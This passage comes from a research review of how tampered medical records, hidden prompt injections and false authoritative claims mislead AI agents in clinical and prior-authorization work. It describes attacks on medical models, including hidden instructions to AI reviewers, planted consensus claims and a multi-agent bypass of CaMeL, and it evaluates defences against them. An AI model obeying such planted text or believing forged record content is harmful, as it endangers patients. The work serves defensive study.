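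The study is better evidence about the cost of forgery than about how easily forged notes would fool a clinic. The unaltered notes were sample templates, and some had placeholder names such as John Doe, which may have made them look fake. The researchers also showed raters only flawless edits, and the raters could not call a doctor's office to check.

The forger's cost, c, depends on the document. A sick note contains few facts, and an employer usually has nothing to compare it with, so c is close to zero. For a convincing false kidney result in a referral letter, c is higher unless the forger already has the patient's records.

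### When software writes the request and judges it

Prior authorization gives clinics and insurers a financial reason to shape what goes in the record. A clinic loses income when an insurer refuses a treatment, and the insurer saves money. AI can now do much of the prior authorization work for both. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the clinic's request, from preparation to appeal, and on the insurer's review. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports that AI-written letters had strong clinical content but were weaker on administrative details.

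#### Medicare's WISeR programme

The clearest public example of the insurer's side is WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a Medicare pilot that began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests, and Medicare has encouraged them to use AI.

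Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). Two safeguards limit the incentive to refuse everything. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Companies that score poorly on quality also earn less.

The programme had a bad start. Between January and March, the agency that runs Medicare sent warning letters to four of the six contractors. It told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. It told the Washington contractor that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed launch.

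The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained government records through a lawsuit, and they include reports of patient harm, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Hanson notes that the warning letters themselves do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Federal officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

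WISeR is still running in early December 2026. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, and a House bill that would have cut off its funding stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR going expires on December 11, so Congress could return to the question within days. Private insurers use AI for this work too. According to Medicare's documents, Medicare Advantage plans already use it to streamline reviews and detect fraud.

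#### What each side could gain from a false record

Suppose an insurer will pay for a back injection only if the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The chart contains only a referral to a physiotherapist, but the clinic's software writes that the patient completed the course. The clinic may have intended this, or the software may have made a mistake. Either way, the insurer's software receives a request that meets the rule.

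WISeR requires human review only for denials, so a false request that the software approves may never reach a clinician. But a contractor that earns money from unpaid claims has a good reason to look for false statements, which raises the clinic's chance of being caught. The same incentive gives the contractor a reason to doubt true statements.

Clinics also learn what gets approved. In the first study of WISeR's effects, researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by about 21% in the first quarter of 2026 but 9% in the second. The researchers suggest the drop shrank because clinicians were learning to meet the requirements, the new process was settling down, or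 both. They could not tell whether patients had needed the injections they didn't get.

Software that drafts thousands of requests and sees the decisions could learn faster than a doctor, and it might raise p without stating anything false. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded the abstracts of scientific papers without changing the science. More than half of the papers that an AI reviewer had recommended rejecting then got a better verdict. If prior authorization software is similarly sensitive to wording, clinics with better drafting software will get more approvals for the same patients.

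Resentment may add to the motive. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) analysed online discussions in which some people wrote that insurers were already using AI to reject requests automatically. These comments don't prove that insurers do so, but a doctor or patient who believes them may feel justified in trying to trick the AI.

### Hidden text written for AI judges

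Scientists have already done something similar. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers on a public preprint server with instructions to AI reviewers hidden in white or microscopic type. In ten papers, the instruction was only to give a positive review; in three, it was to recommend acceptance; and in two, it was to do both. The instructions in the other three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

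These authors risked their reputations when they could not have known whether any reviewer would use AI, but adding the sentence took almost no effort. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin points out that a real trap would contain a harmless instruction, such as to review a different paper, whereas all of these instructions favoured the author.

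The count is a minimum, because authors could have hidden text in the confidential version sent to a journal and removed it before posting the paper publicly. Lin found the 18 papers by searching for typical phrases. This worked because people had copied the phrases from one another, and seven papers contained exactly the same words.

In 2026, Matthew Elliott was suing the New York Bariatric Group, a health care provider, without a lawyer. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that in July he filed a motion with instructions in tiny white type telling any AI model to agree with him. The judge, who was reading the motion on paper, noticed odd gaps. The court does not use AI to process filings, so the attempt could not have worked on it, but the other side's lawyers might have used a model to read the motion.

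Elliott said he was auditing the court's systems. He continued to hide messages after a warning, and the judge took away his right to file electronically, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). He could still pursue his case on paper, so the loss (L) was small for someone in his position.

### Would anyone bother, when ordinary fraud already pays?

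A fraud investigator might object that criminals don't need injection. Kaiser's alleged scheme made a lot of money without giving any commands to a machine. A false statement can fool a clerk or an agent, so the forger doesn't need to know which will read it.

Job applications provide the best evidence on this point. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for text hidden from human readers. They found it in 2,030, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained no instructions. Applicants had mostly hidden extra skills or invented experience for the software to count. The study's percentages imply that roughly 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a command to the software.

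Much of this predates language models. Between 2019 and 2023, 0.6% to 0.8% of the résumés in the longer-running of the two collections contained hidden text, which could fool an ordinary keyword search. The share rose to 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick.

They had reason to be cautious, because hidden text is cheap to find. The detector searches for type that is tiny or matches the background, then uses a language model to judge whether the passage was hidden deliberately. It costs about $0.0001 per file, or $20 for the whole collection, and about 86% of the résumés it flagged contained a manipulation attempt. Detectors that read only the text did much worse, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other.

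The objection mostly holds for providers. They can write a false note under their own name, and a hidden command would increase their risk without adding much to their income. The objection is weaker for people who cannot write in the chart, such as a patient who can reach the agent only through an uploaded letter. It fails for a thief who wants the agent to send out other people's notes, because a false kidney result would not make the agent do that.

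### Has it happened to a real patient?

Brief searches of news coverage, the web, the medical database PubMed and research preprints in December 2026 found no confirmed prompt injection through a real patient's record. An entry in an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards, *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026), describes researchers' tests of chatbots rather than an actual attack. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) found no publicly documented large-scale breach in health care attributed to a flaw specific to generative AI.

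Besides Mindgard's test of Doctronic, there is a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, which says its researchers needed only two hours to work out a complete attack on a widely used medical note-taking assistant. The attack began with a hidden injection and ended with the theft of passwords and health data. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, and it does not describe an attack by anyone else. Academic experiments often don't examine how an attacker would get access to the record. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), for example, inserts the attacker's text directly into it.

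The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. If a hidden instruction makes an agent leave a blood thinner out of a summary, the omission looks like those agents make anyway, and a doctor who notices it will probably just correct it. Lin could find the 18 manuscripts because they were public, and Zhang and colleagues had access to a recruitment company's files. Medical records are confidential, so a hospital would have to search its own documents this way.

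## Whether models believe false records, and whether they can check them

Nobody has confirmed an attack through a real patient's record, so the evidence on what tampered text does to a model comes from experiments. These measure whether a model obeys planted text and whether it believes it. A model obeys when it carries out a planted instruction, for example by leaving out the blood thinner because of an instruction in white type in the referral letter. It believes, in the only sense that applies to a program, when its answer changes as though a false claim were true, for example when it orders the scan because the letter cites an invented consensus that the dye is safe.

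A defence that stops commands may do nothing about false statements, and some of the best-known experiments tested both at once.

### Experiments that combine commands and claims

Lee and colleagues, whose invented guidelines led some models to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times on each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The attacks included promoting red ginseng to patients with diabetes or cancer, and oxycodone to patients with a cough or a headache. In 102 of the 108 attempts (94%), the model recommended the unsafe product in its main advice, and in 75 it was still recommending it two turns later. Without the attack, the models gave such advice in only 4 of 108 conversations.

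Claude 3 Haiku accounted for all six failures, including the three attempts with thalidomide. But the models tested were small and cheap even at the time. In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario five times each on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it worked 14 times out of 15.

In all of these tests, code inserted the text into the patient's own message. For the larger models, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, which changed the first message before it reached the model. A model is supposed to act on the user's message, so text placed there has more authority than a letter in a chart. The models gave dangerous advice under these attacks, but a forged letter with the same wording would probably be less effective.

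*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested both positions. Only 1,226 of the benchmark's 9,697 cases are attacks. In 644 of these, the planted text is in the user's question, and in 582 it is in a document the system retrieved, such as a forged guideline update. The rest are ordinary or borderline questions, which help show whether a defence makes a model less useful. The researchers ran 13 models with downloadable weights, all now old, including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and the medical models MedGemma and Meditron.

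Another model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 4. Lee, Jang and Choi counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least 2, and as seriously harmful if it scored at least 3. The two rates often diverged. A larger share of the failures were moderate when the attack came through a document than when it came through the question. A defence that lowered the success rate did not always lower the rate of serious harm, so a hospital that looked only at attack success could choose a defence that mostly prevents the milder errors.

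The absolute rates should be read with some caution. Only 73% of the scoring model's judgements were in a usable format, and the main results count the rest as unsafe answers. Every attack through a document also assumes that the system has already retrieved the poisoned document.

### False claims without a command

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested belief more directly in a *Lancet Digital Health* study. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. The prompts used social media conversations, 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked, and real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. The researchers presented each prompt once in plain form and ten times with a faulty argument,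 such as circular reasoning. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives lower figures of nine models and over a million prompts. It includes the example of a note advising a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

The models tested accepted false medical claims more often when the claims appeared in discharge notes than when they appeared on social media, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Trusting discharge notes more is sensible when the notes are genuine, but it also helps anyone who can forge one.

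Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured in *MedMisBench* how often a single false sentence makes a model abandon a correct answer. They had Gemini 3 Flash write 48,889 false sentences supporting the wrong options for 10,932 medical questions from five existing collections. They then tested 11 configurations of seven models, first with the question alone and then with one false sentence added. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. With the false sentence added, the models got 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly wrong, usually by switching to the option the sentence supported.

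Models gave up 69.5% of their correct answers when the claim seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, but only 18.5% when it was presented as the patient's own belief. When the claim had no stated source, they gave up 65.2%. An attacker may therefore not need to fake an authoritative source, as long as the claim doesn't appear to come from the patient.

This makes summaries riskier. Suppose the man with chest pain writes in a portal message that a specialist has doubled the dose of his blood thinner. If an agent's summary records only the new dose, the next agent can't tell that the claim came from the patient. Leaving out the three or four words that identify the source turns the kind of claim models resist best into a kind they usually accept.

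The effect also depended on the content inserted. Models lost 64.1% of their correct answers when given invented exceptions, such as a made-up reason not to give a drug, and 60.9% when given false numerical thresholds. They lost only 20.9% when given irrelevant but striking details, so a true statement placed to distract, like the shellfish allergy, may be a weaker attack than a false rule.

More reasoning did not reliably help. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model lost after reading one false sentence.

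| Model | With little or no reasoning | With more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy without false sentences, at 83.5%, so a good exam score is a poor predictor of how well a model resists them.

The loss fell to 18.7% when Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a true sentence for the right option, along with false ones for all the others. An agent may do better, too, when the chart states the truth elsewhere. It would be most vulnerable with a new patient whose only document is the forged letter.

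A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 answers that three of the stronger configurations gave after reading false sentences. The panel judged that 34 of them (38%) were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could cause serious harm. That rate can't be applied to all answers, because 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, a much higher share than in the benchmark as a whole. The panel also checked a sample of the questions and, for about one in six, did not agree that the original answer was still correct after the added sentence, so some of the models' changed answers were reasonable.

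### Why several agents may be no better than one

In *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026), researchers at George Mason University used two published designs to test whether a group of agents would catch a false note that a single agent misses. MDAgents rates a case's complexity and gives it to one simulated clinician or to a team. In MedAgents, simulated specialists discuss the case until they agree. The researchers ran MDAgents on two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and MedAgents mainly on Qwen.

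The main test used 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each case description ended with an added passage that argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer. The passage had eight versions, two that commanded the model and six that tried to persuade it. An attack succeeded if the system answered correctly without the passage but switched to the attacker's answer with it.

| System | Success with Qwen | Success with Llama |
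|---|---|---|
| Single model | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| MDAgents | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MedAgents | 21.7% | Not in the main test |

One case concerned a newborn whose mother had HIV. MDAgents correctly recommended zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. After the researchers added a note claiming that experts had agreed on another course, MDAgents recommended reassurance and follow-up instead.

Discussion helps when the agents make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. But a second opinion is not independent if it comes from an agent that read the same forged letter, and here all the agents read the same passage. In teams running on Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about one case in five without an attack, and in almost two thirds of cases with one.

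### Filters that look for injected text

The George Mason researchers also tested seven existing defences. PromptGuard 2 is a small model that classifies text as injected or not. When it flags a record, the system using it gives no answer. PromptArmor uses a larger model to find injected text and then removes that text. Meta-SecAlign is a Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside text. The next table gives the attack success rate for MDAgents on Llama.

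| What the passage did | No defence | PromptGuard 2 | PromptArmor | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the model to ignore its instructions | 99.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 68.6% |
| Told the model to play another character | 97.1% | 0% | 2.3% | 78.6% |
| Cited an invented study | 74.6% | 74.6% | 54.9% | 46.8% |
| Claimed an expert consensus | 53.4% | 53.4% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| Imitated a decision-support alert | 34.7% | 34.7% | 21.4% | 37.0% |
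| Gave a self-described specialist's opinion | 35.8% | 35.8% | 1.2% | 45.3% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped every command but had no effect on the persuasive passages. PromptArmor did better, probably because a larger model can recognise that an unknown specialist declaring which answer is right does not belong in a case description. It had more trouble with the consensus note, which reads like something a hospital team might write. It flagged none of the false sentences from MedMisBench and MPIB.

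Filters that withhold an answer could also let an attacker delay a patient's treatment by planting an obvious command in the chart, so that the agent refuses to process it. A clinic would need a person to take over those cases.

Warnings in the agent's instructions had mixed effects. Telling the system that the record might contain text meant to redirect it cut attack success from 26.8% to 18.7% for MDAgents on Qwen but did not help on Llama. Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added medical information might be false or misleading, which reduced the loss of correct answers by 10 to 14 percentage points. Most of the loss remained, even though the warning described the attack exactly.

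### Does resistance to commands carry over to false facts?

Developers have made their models more resistant to injection. In a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a September 2026 system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

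A single figure for a model can mislead, however, because resistance depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026 and since followed by several newer ones. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With up to 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. An agent that works through an insurer's web portal is closer to the screen-based setting.

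These tests measure how often planted text makes an agent do something for the attacker, not whether the agent accepts a false kidney result. There are several reasons to doubt that progress on the first problem will solve the second.

Meta-SecAlign comes closest to a direct test, because its developers trained it specifically to resist commands. As a single model, it followed the order to ignore its instructions 61.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary Llama. But five of the six passages without commands worked more often on it than on ordinary Llama. The claimed consensus, for example, worked 51.6% of the time on Meta-SecAlign and 44.9% on ordinary Llama. Meta-SecAlign also did worse on the exam without any attack, so some of the difference may come from a general loss of ability.

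The comparison between Qwen and Llama supports the same conclusion. The command to play another character worked 4.1% of the time on Qwen and 98.2% on Llama, again as single models, so Qwen was far better at ignoring it. Qwen was only slightly better at rejecting the claimed consensus, which worked 36.9% of the time on Qwen and 44.9% on Llama.

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out the same month, but false sentences in MedMisBench turned about 40% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Both the models and the tasks differ, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the other two.

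There is also a general reason to expect models to resist planted orders better than false claims. A developer can teach a model never to take orders from a document, and the model will still be about as useful. But an agent that ignored every claim in a chart would be useless.

Better medical knowledge should help models catch some false claims. When Zhou and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web on an especially hard set of questions, the share of its correct answers that it lost fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with search. A search can expose a false claim about medicine, such as an invented rule on dyes and kidneys, but it can't show whether a particular patient's kidney function is 28 or 82. Newer models will probably get better at checking medical claims, but to check a patient's data they need a reliable source of information about that patient.

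### Asking the model to check

A model that follows a planted passage will often reject it when asked to check it. After successful attacks, the George Mason researchers asked the same model to compare the passage with the patient's findings, and it rejected the passage in 84–89% of cases. The models had the necessary medical knowledge but did not use it while answering the question.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in conversations where misleading documents accumulated over several turns. The six scenarios covered health, finance, technical safety and the environment. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions in 51% of cases but gave dangerous final advice in 67%. Mistral-7B acknowledged them in 12% and gave dangerous advice in 18%. When asked to reconcile the evidence before giving advice, the models mentioned contradictions almost every time,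 but their advice was not consistently safer.

The percentages are not reliable, because the models were small and old and the automated judges overestimated danger about threefold. Human reviewers confirmed the main pattern, that noticing a contradiction does not lead to safe advice. This suggests that a clinic should not be reassured when an agent's summary mentions conflicting evidence. The clinic also needs a safeguard that stops the agent from acting on the false evidence.

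### The four-step defence

The George Mason defence does this by removing unsupported statements before the system answers again. It relies on the distinction in SOAP notes between findings and clinical judgements. Suppose the referral letter correctly gives the man's kidney function as 28, but someone has added a claim that specialists consider the dye safe for everyone. The clinic's agent has read the letter and recommended the scan with dye. The defence would then work like this:

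1. **Label.** A small model reads the letter one sentence at a time and labels each as a finding or a judgement. The tight chest on stairs and the kidney result are findings. The suspected angina and the claim about the dye are judgements.
2. **Screen.** A larger model checks whether any judgement supports the agent's recommendation or rules out an alternative. If none does, the recommendation stands. Here the claim about the dye supports the scan, so the process continues.
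3. **Check.** The larger model compares each judgement with the findings and its own medical knowledge. It does not see the agent's recommendation, and its instructions tell it to disregard who supposedly made each claim. The suspected angina fits the symptoms and passes. The claim about the dye fails, because a kidney function of 28 makes the dye risky.
4. **Decide again.** The software removes the failed sentence and leaves the rest of the letter unchanged. The agent reads this version and makes its final recommendation.

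The first step stops the planted claim from being used as evidence for itself. When the researchers skipped this step and checked judgements against the whole record, the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 33–40% of cases, compared with 10% when they used all the steps. Telling the checker to ignore the source also makes sense, given how much an authoritative source affected the models in MedMisBench.

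#### Results

On the licensing exam questions, the defence reduced attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system. The best existing filter, PromptArmor, reduced it only to between 9.9% and 23.9%. Accuracy without an attack changed by less than half a percentage point. In a smaller test of 100 questions with MedGemma, a medical model, attack success for MDAgents fell from 53.7% to 6.0%.

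The new defence was less effective on the forged documents from MPIB, where the systems wrote free-text advice. MDAgents on Qwen gave harmful advice in 154 of 582 cases without the defence and 82 with it. The new defence also let more commands through than PromptArmor did. On MDAgents with Llama, the two commands succeeded about 15% of the time with the new defence and 2% with PromptArmor. A hospital could reasonably use PromptArmor to filter commands and the new defence to check judgements, although the researchers did not test that combination.

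The tests included attackers who knew how the defence worked. They used three attacks: disguising a recommendation as a finding, arguing against the other answers without naming their own, and saying that someone had already verified their claim. These attacks succeeded in 3–14% of cases with the defence and 19–52% without it.

Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could adapt. In this test, the attacker was a model that saw the system's answer and rewrote the planted passage up to five times. It succeeded in 27–35% of cases with the defence and 54–84% without it. A patient using a chatbot would see the system's answers, as would a clinic that sends requests to an insurer and receives its decisions, but someone who forges a faxed letter would rarely see what the clinic's agent recommended.

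#### The loss of true notes

The defence also removes some correct judgements. To measure this, the researchers added notes that supported the right answer.

| Questions | No added note | True note added | True note added, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Hardest set from MedMisBench | 37% | 83% | 52% |

These accuracy rates are for MDAgents on Qwen. The checker keeps only the notes it can confirm, so it tends to delete notes on subjects on which it has little information. When deleting a true note led to a wrong answer, the question was usually one the system could not answer without that note.

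This is a serious drawback in medicine, because doctors ask specialists about their hardest cases. The model could classify a specialist's correct but unusual recommendation as unsupported. The software could instead mark the sentence as doubtful and show it to a doctor, who can recognise good advice that the model cannot. That would take more of the doctor's time, and a doctor who sees too many warnings may start to ignore them.

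### What happens when the finding is false

The defence treats every finding in the record as true. The researchers say that a false finding, such as an altered laboratory value, is outside its scope.

The kidney result shows why. Suppose the original letter also contains the family doctor's warning that the man's kidneys are too weak for the dye, and the forger changes the result from 28 to 82 but overlooks the warning.

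| | Planted claim that the dye is safe | Kidney result changed to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function in the letter | 28 (true) | 82 (false) |
| Judgement that conflicts with it | The planted claim | The doctor's true warning |
| What the checker would probably do | Remove the planted claim | Remove the true warning |
| Likely recommendation | A test without the dye | The scan with the dye |

In the second case, the letter contradicts itself, and a careful cardiologist might notice and call the family doctor. The defence could remove that clue, because its rule that findings overrule judgements would resolve the contradiction in favour of the false number. This example is hypothetical, but it follows from how the method works.

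An agent might also catch the false result by comparing it with earlier ones. If the clinic's own record shows kidney function of 31, 30 and 28 over the past year, a sudden rise to 82 is suspicious. An agent with access to those results could flag it, although it still could not tell which number was correct. This check does not work for a new patient, who has no earlier results at the clinic, and a forger who knows the chart can choose a less surprising number. To know whether the value is correct, someone has to check it with the laboratory that produced it.

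The George Mason researchers also define a finding broadly, including past diagnoses, current medicines and completed treatments as well as symptoms and test results. Most false entries in documented fraud cases would therefore count as findings, which the defence treats as reliable. For example, Shipman invented symptoms, the impostor in Lind Weaver's case left a history of diabetes in her chart, and Health Care Solutions Network recorded treatment that never took place. The defence is best suited to false recommendations and invented expert opinions, which are convenient to test in experiments but less common in known fraud cases.

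### What exam questions cannot show about real charts

Exam questions have one agreed answer, so researchers can measure exactly when a false sentence changes a model's answer. But the questions are also short, and their writers include the facts that matter and make sure they fit together. In the George Mason experiments on the licensing exam, the planted passage always came at the end of the case. In a hospital chart, it could be one sentence among thousands, and the agent might never retrieve it. It could also be copied into several notes, which would make it seem better supported.

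Real charts are long, which also raises the cost of checking them. The George Mason defence cost about $2 for every 1,000 exam cases. It calls its labelling model once per sentence, so checking a chart with a thousand times as many sentences as an exam case might cost about $2 each time an agent used it. That is affordable for a decision about surgery but expensive for a routine search.

Most of the tests also assume that an attack is present, but tampering is probably rare in ordinary charts. On untampered exam cases, the defence changed about 0.2% of correct answers. On tampered ones, it lowered attack success by 23 percentage points for MDAgents on Qwen. At those rates, it would prevent more errors than it caused only if more than about 0.9% of records contained an attack, ignoring any wrong answers it happened to correct. A hospital might still accept more errors overall to prevent attacks,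 because an attacker can choose the most dangerous error. It could also limit the check to outside documents, or to decisions such as opioid prescriptions, where tampering is more likely or would do more harm.

An exam answer is also a single choice, whereas an agent may look up more information, draft an order and wait for a doctor to sign it. Some of these steps could expose a false claim, and others could spread it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is little help in predicting whether a false claim would more often be exposed or spread.

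Finally, real charts contain many honest mistakes, like those in the copied notes that Grattan and colleagues reviewed. A checker that relies on such notes would sometimes reject a correct judgement because of an old mistake, even if nobody had tampered with the chart.

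## Limiting what an agent may do after reading a record

Some tampering will get past any check on the text, because nothing in a forged letter reveals that a kidney result of 82 should be 28. A hospital can still limit what a misled agent does next.

### Authority and least privilege

An agent's authority is what its operator allows it to do. In health care, this mostly means which records it can read, what it can write in them, whom it can message and what it can order. Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. An agent that summarises the referral letter about the man with chest pain needs to read his chart and write a draft. If it has no tool for sending email, a hidden instruction to email his notes to an outside address will fail even if the model tries to follow it.

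Least privilege works well against harms that require access the agent's task does not, such as leaking another patient's chart or calling the wrong tool. It is much weaker against harms the agent can do with the access its task requires. An agent that writes medical reports has to be able to write a diagnosis, so it can also write a false one.

The two are harder to separate when one agent has two jobs. Suppose the heart clinic uses one agent to summarise letters and renew prescriptions, and someone has tampered with the letter it reads.

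| What the agent does | If a doctor asked for a summary | If a doctor asked it to renew the blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the man's notes to an outside address | Outside the task | Outside the task |
| Leaves the blood thinner out of the summary | Inside | Does not arise |
| Renews a blood thinner that a doctor had stopped | Outside | Inside |
| Doubles the dose because the letter claims a specialist did | Outside | Depends on whether a renewal can change the dose |

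A fixed list of permitted tools cannot block unrequested renewals without also blocking requested ones, because the agent uses the same tool for both. The clinic could withhold the renewal tool until a doctor requests a renewal, or it could use two agents, one to summarize records and one to renew drugs. Using two agents helps less if the second relies on the first's summaries, since a summary could still contain a false dose.

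The clinic can also narrow the agent's task. If a renewal can only repeat the last prescription in the clinic's own system, ordinary software can block an attempt to double the dose.

### Fixing the plan before reading the letter

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, ties an agent's authority to each request. It uses one model to plan and another to read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. If a cardiologist asked for a summary of the letter and wanted it sent to the clinic's nurse, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

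1. The planning model receives the cardiologist's request and a description of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, has the other model summarise it and sends the summary to the nurse.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the letter.
3. The reading model summarises the letter. It has no tools, so it cannot carry out an instruction to send or order anything.
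4. The interpreter stores the summary with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against the hospital's rules, for example that only clinic staff may receive a patient's notes.

A hidden instruction to send the notes elsewhere cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without access to the letter.

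Planted text can still change the information that the program handles. The reading model may leave out the blood thinner, and the nurse will then receive the incomplete summary as planned. Planted text can also change which action the program takes. Suppose the plan is to order the scan with dye if the man's kidney function is above 30, and otherwise to alert the cardiologist. Changing the recorded value from 28 to 82 makes the interpreter order the scan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach because the plan allowed both outcomes, although ordering the scan could be the most dangerous outcome for this patient.

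A hospital could use CaMeL's labels to forbid any order that relies on a kidney result from an outside letter. That rule would stop this forgery, but it would also delay care for new patients whose only results come from elsewhere. It would not stop a forgery by an employee who altered the hospital's own data.

#### The cost in usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. CaMeL reduced task success more when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it in groups of agents that delegate work to one another. On 112 tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

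One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's results before it has seen any. Medical charts would probably make this worse, because what a doctor looks up next often depends on the last note. *ROPE* (2026) objects more generally that holding an agent to a predicted plan penalises harmless departures as well as attacks.

#### When agents instruct other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL. They built three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent fetched the data, a coordinating agent summarised it, and a third was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent's program put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as trusted instructions and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.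 A hospital would run the same risk if the agent that summarises letters also wrote instructions for an agent that places orders.

The researchers' solution is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. On AssetOpsBench, the separate channels lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

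The protections mostly helped older models. Without any of them, the attacks worked 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. A hospital with a recent model would therefore be giving up usefulness mainly to guard against attacks that are not in this benchmark. That may still be worthwhile because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, attackers who adapted their methods have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests.

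A simplified version of CaMeL may not protect an agent enough. *INFUSE* (2026) tested one that checked the agent's commands against a policy based on the user's request but left out the full interpreter and the separate reading model, and found no clear drop in attack success.

### A test on medical reports

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested least privilege in a medical application that writes reports on hospital visits. For patients with suspected Covid-19, the report also states whether they have the disease and how likely it is. The patient records were synthetic.

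In the original design, a single agent had every tool and handled different users' requests in the same conversation. The application also stored its prompts where a logged-in user could change them. The new design divided the work among four agents. The first chose which agents and tools a report needed, without seeing any patient data. The second retrieved the patient's records. The third looked up similar X-rays and ran Covid-Net, a neural network that detects signs of Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The fourth wrote the report.

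Kearns also moved the prompts to the server, where users could not change them, and added a filter for phrases typical of injection. A policy file listed the tools each agent could call, and the software blocked all other calls.

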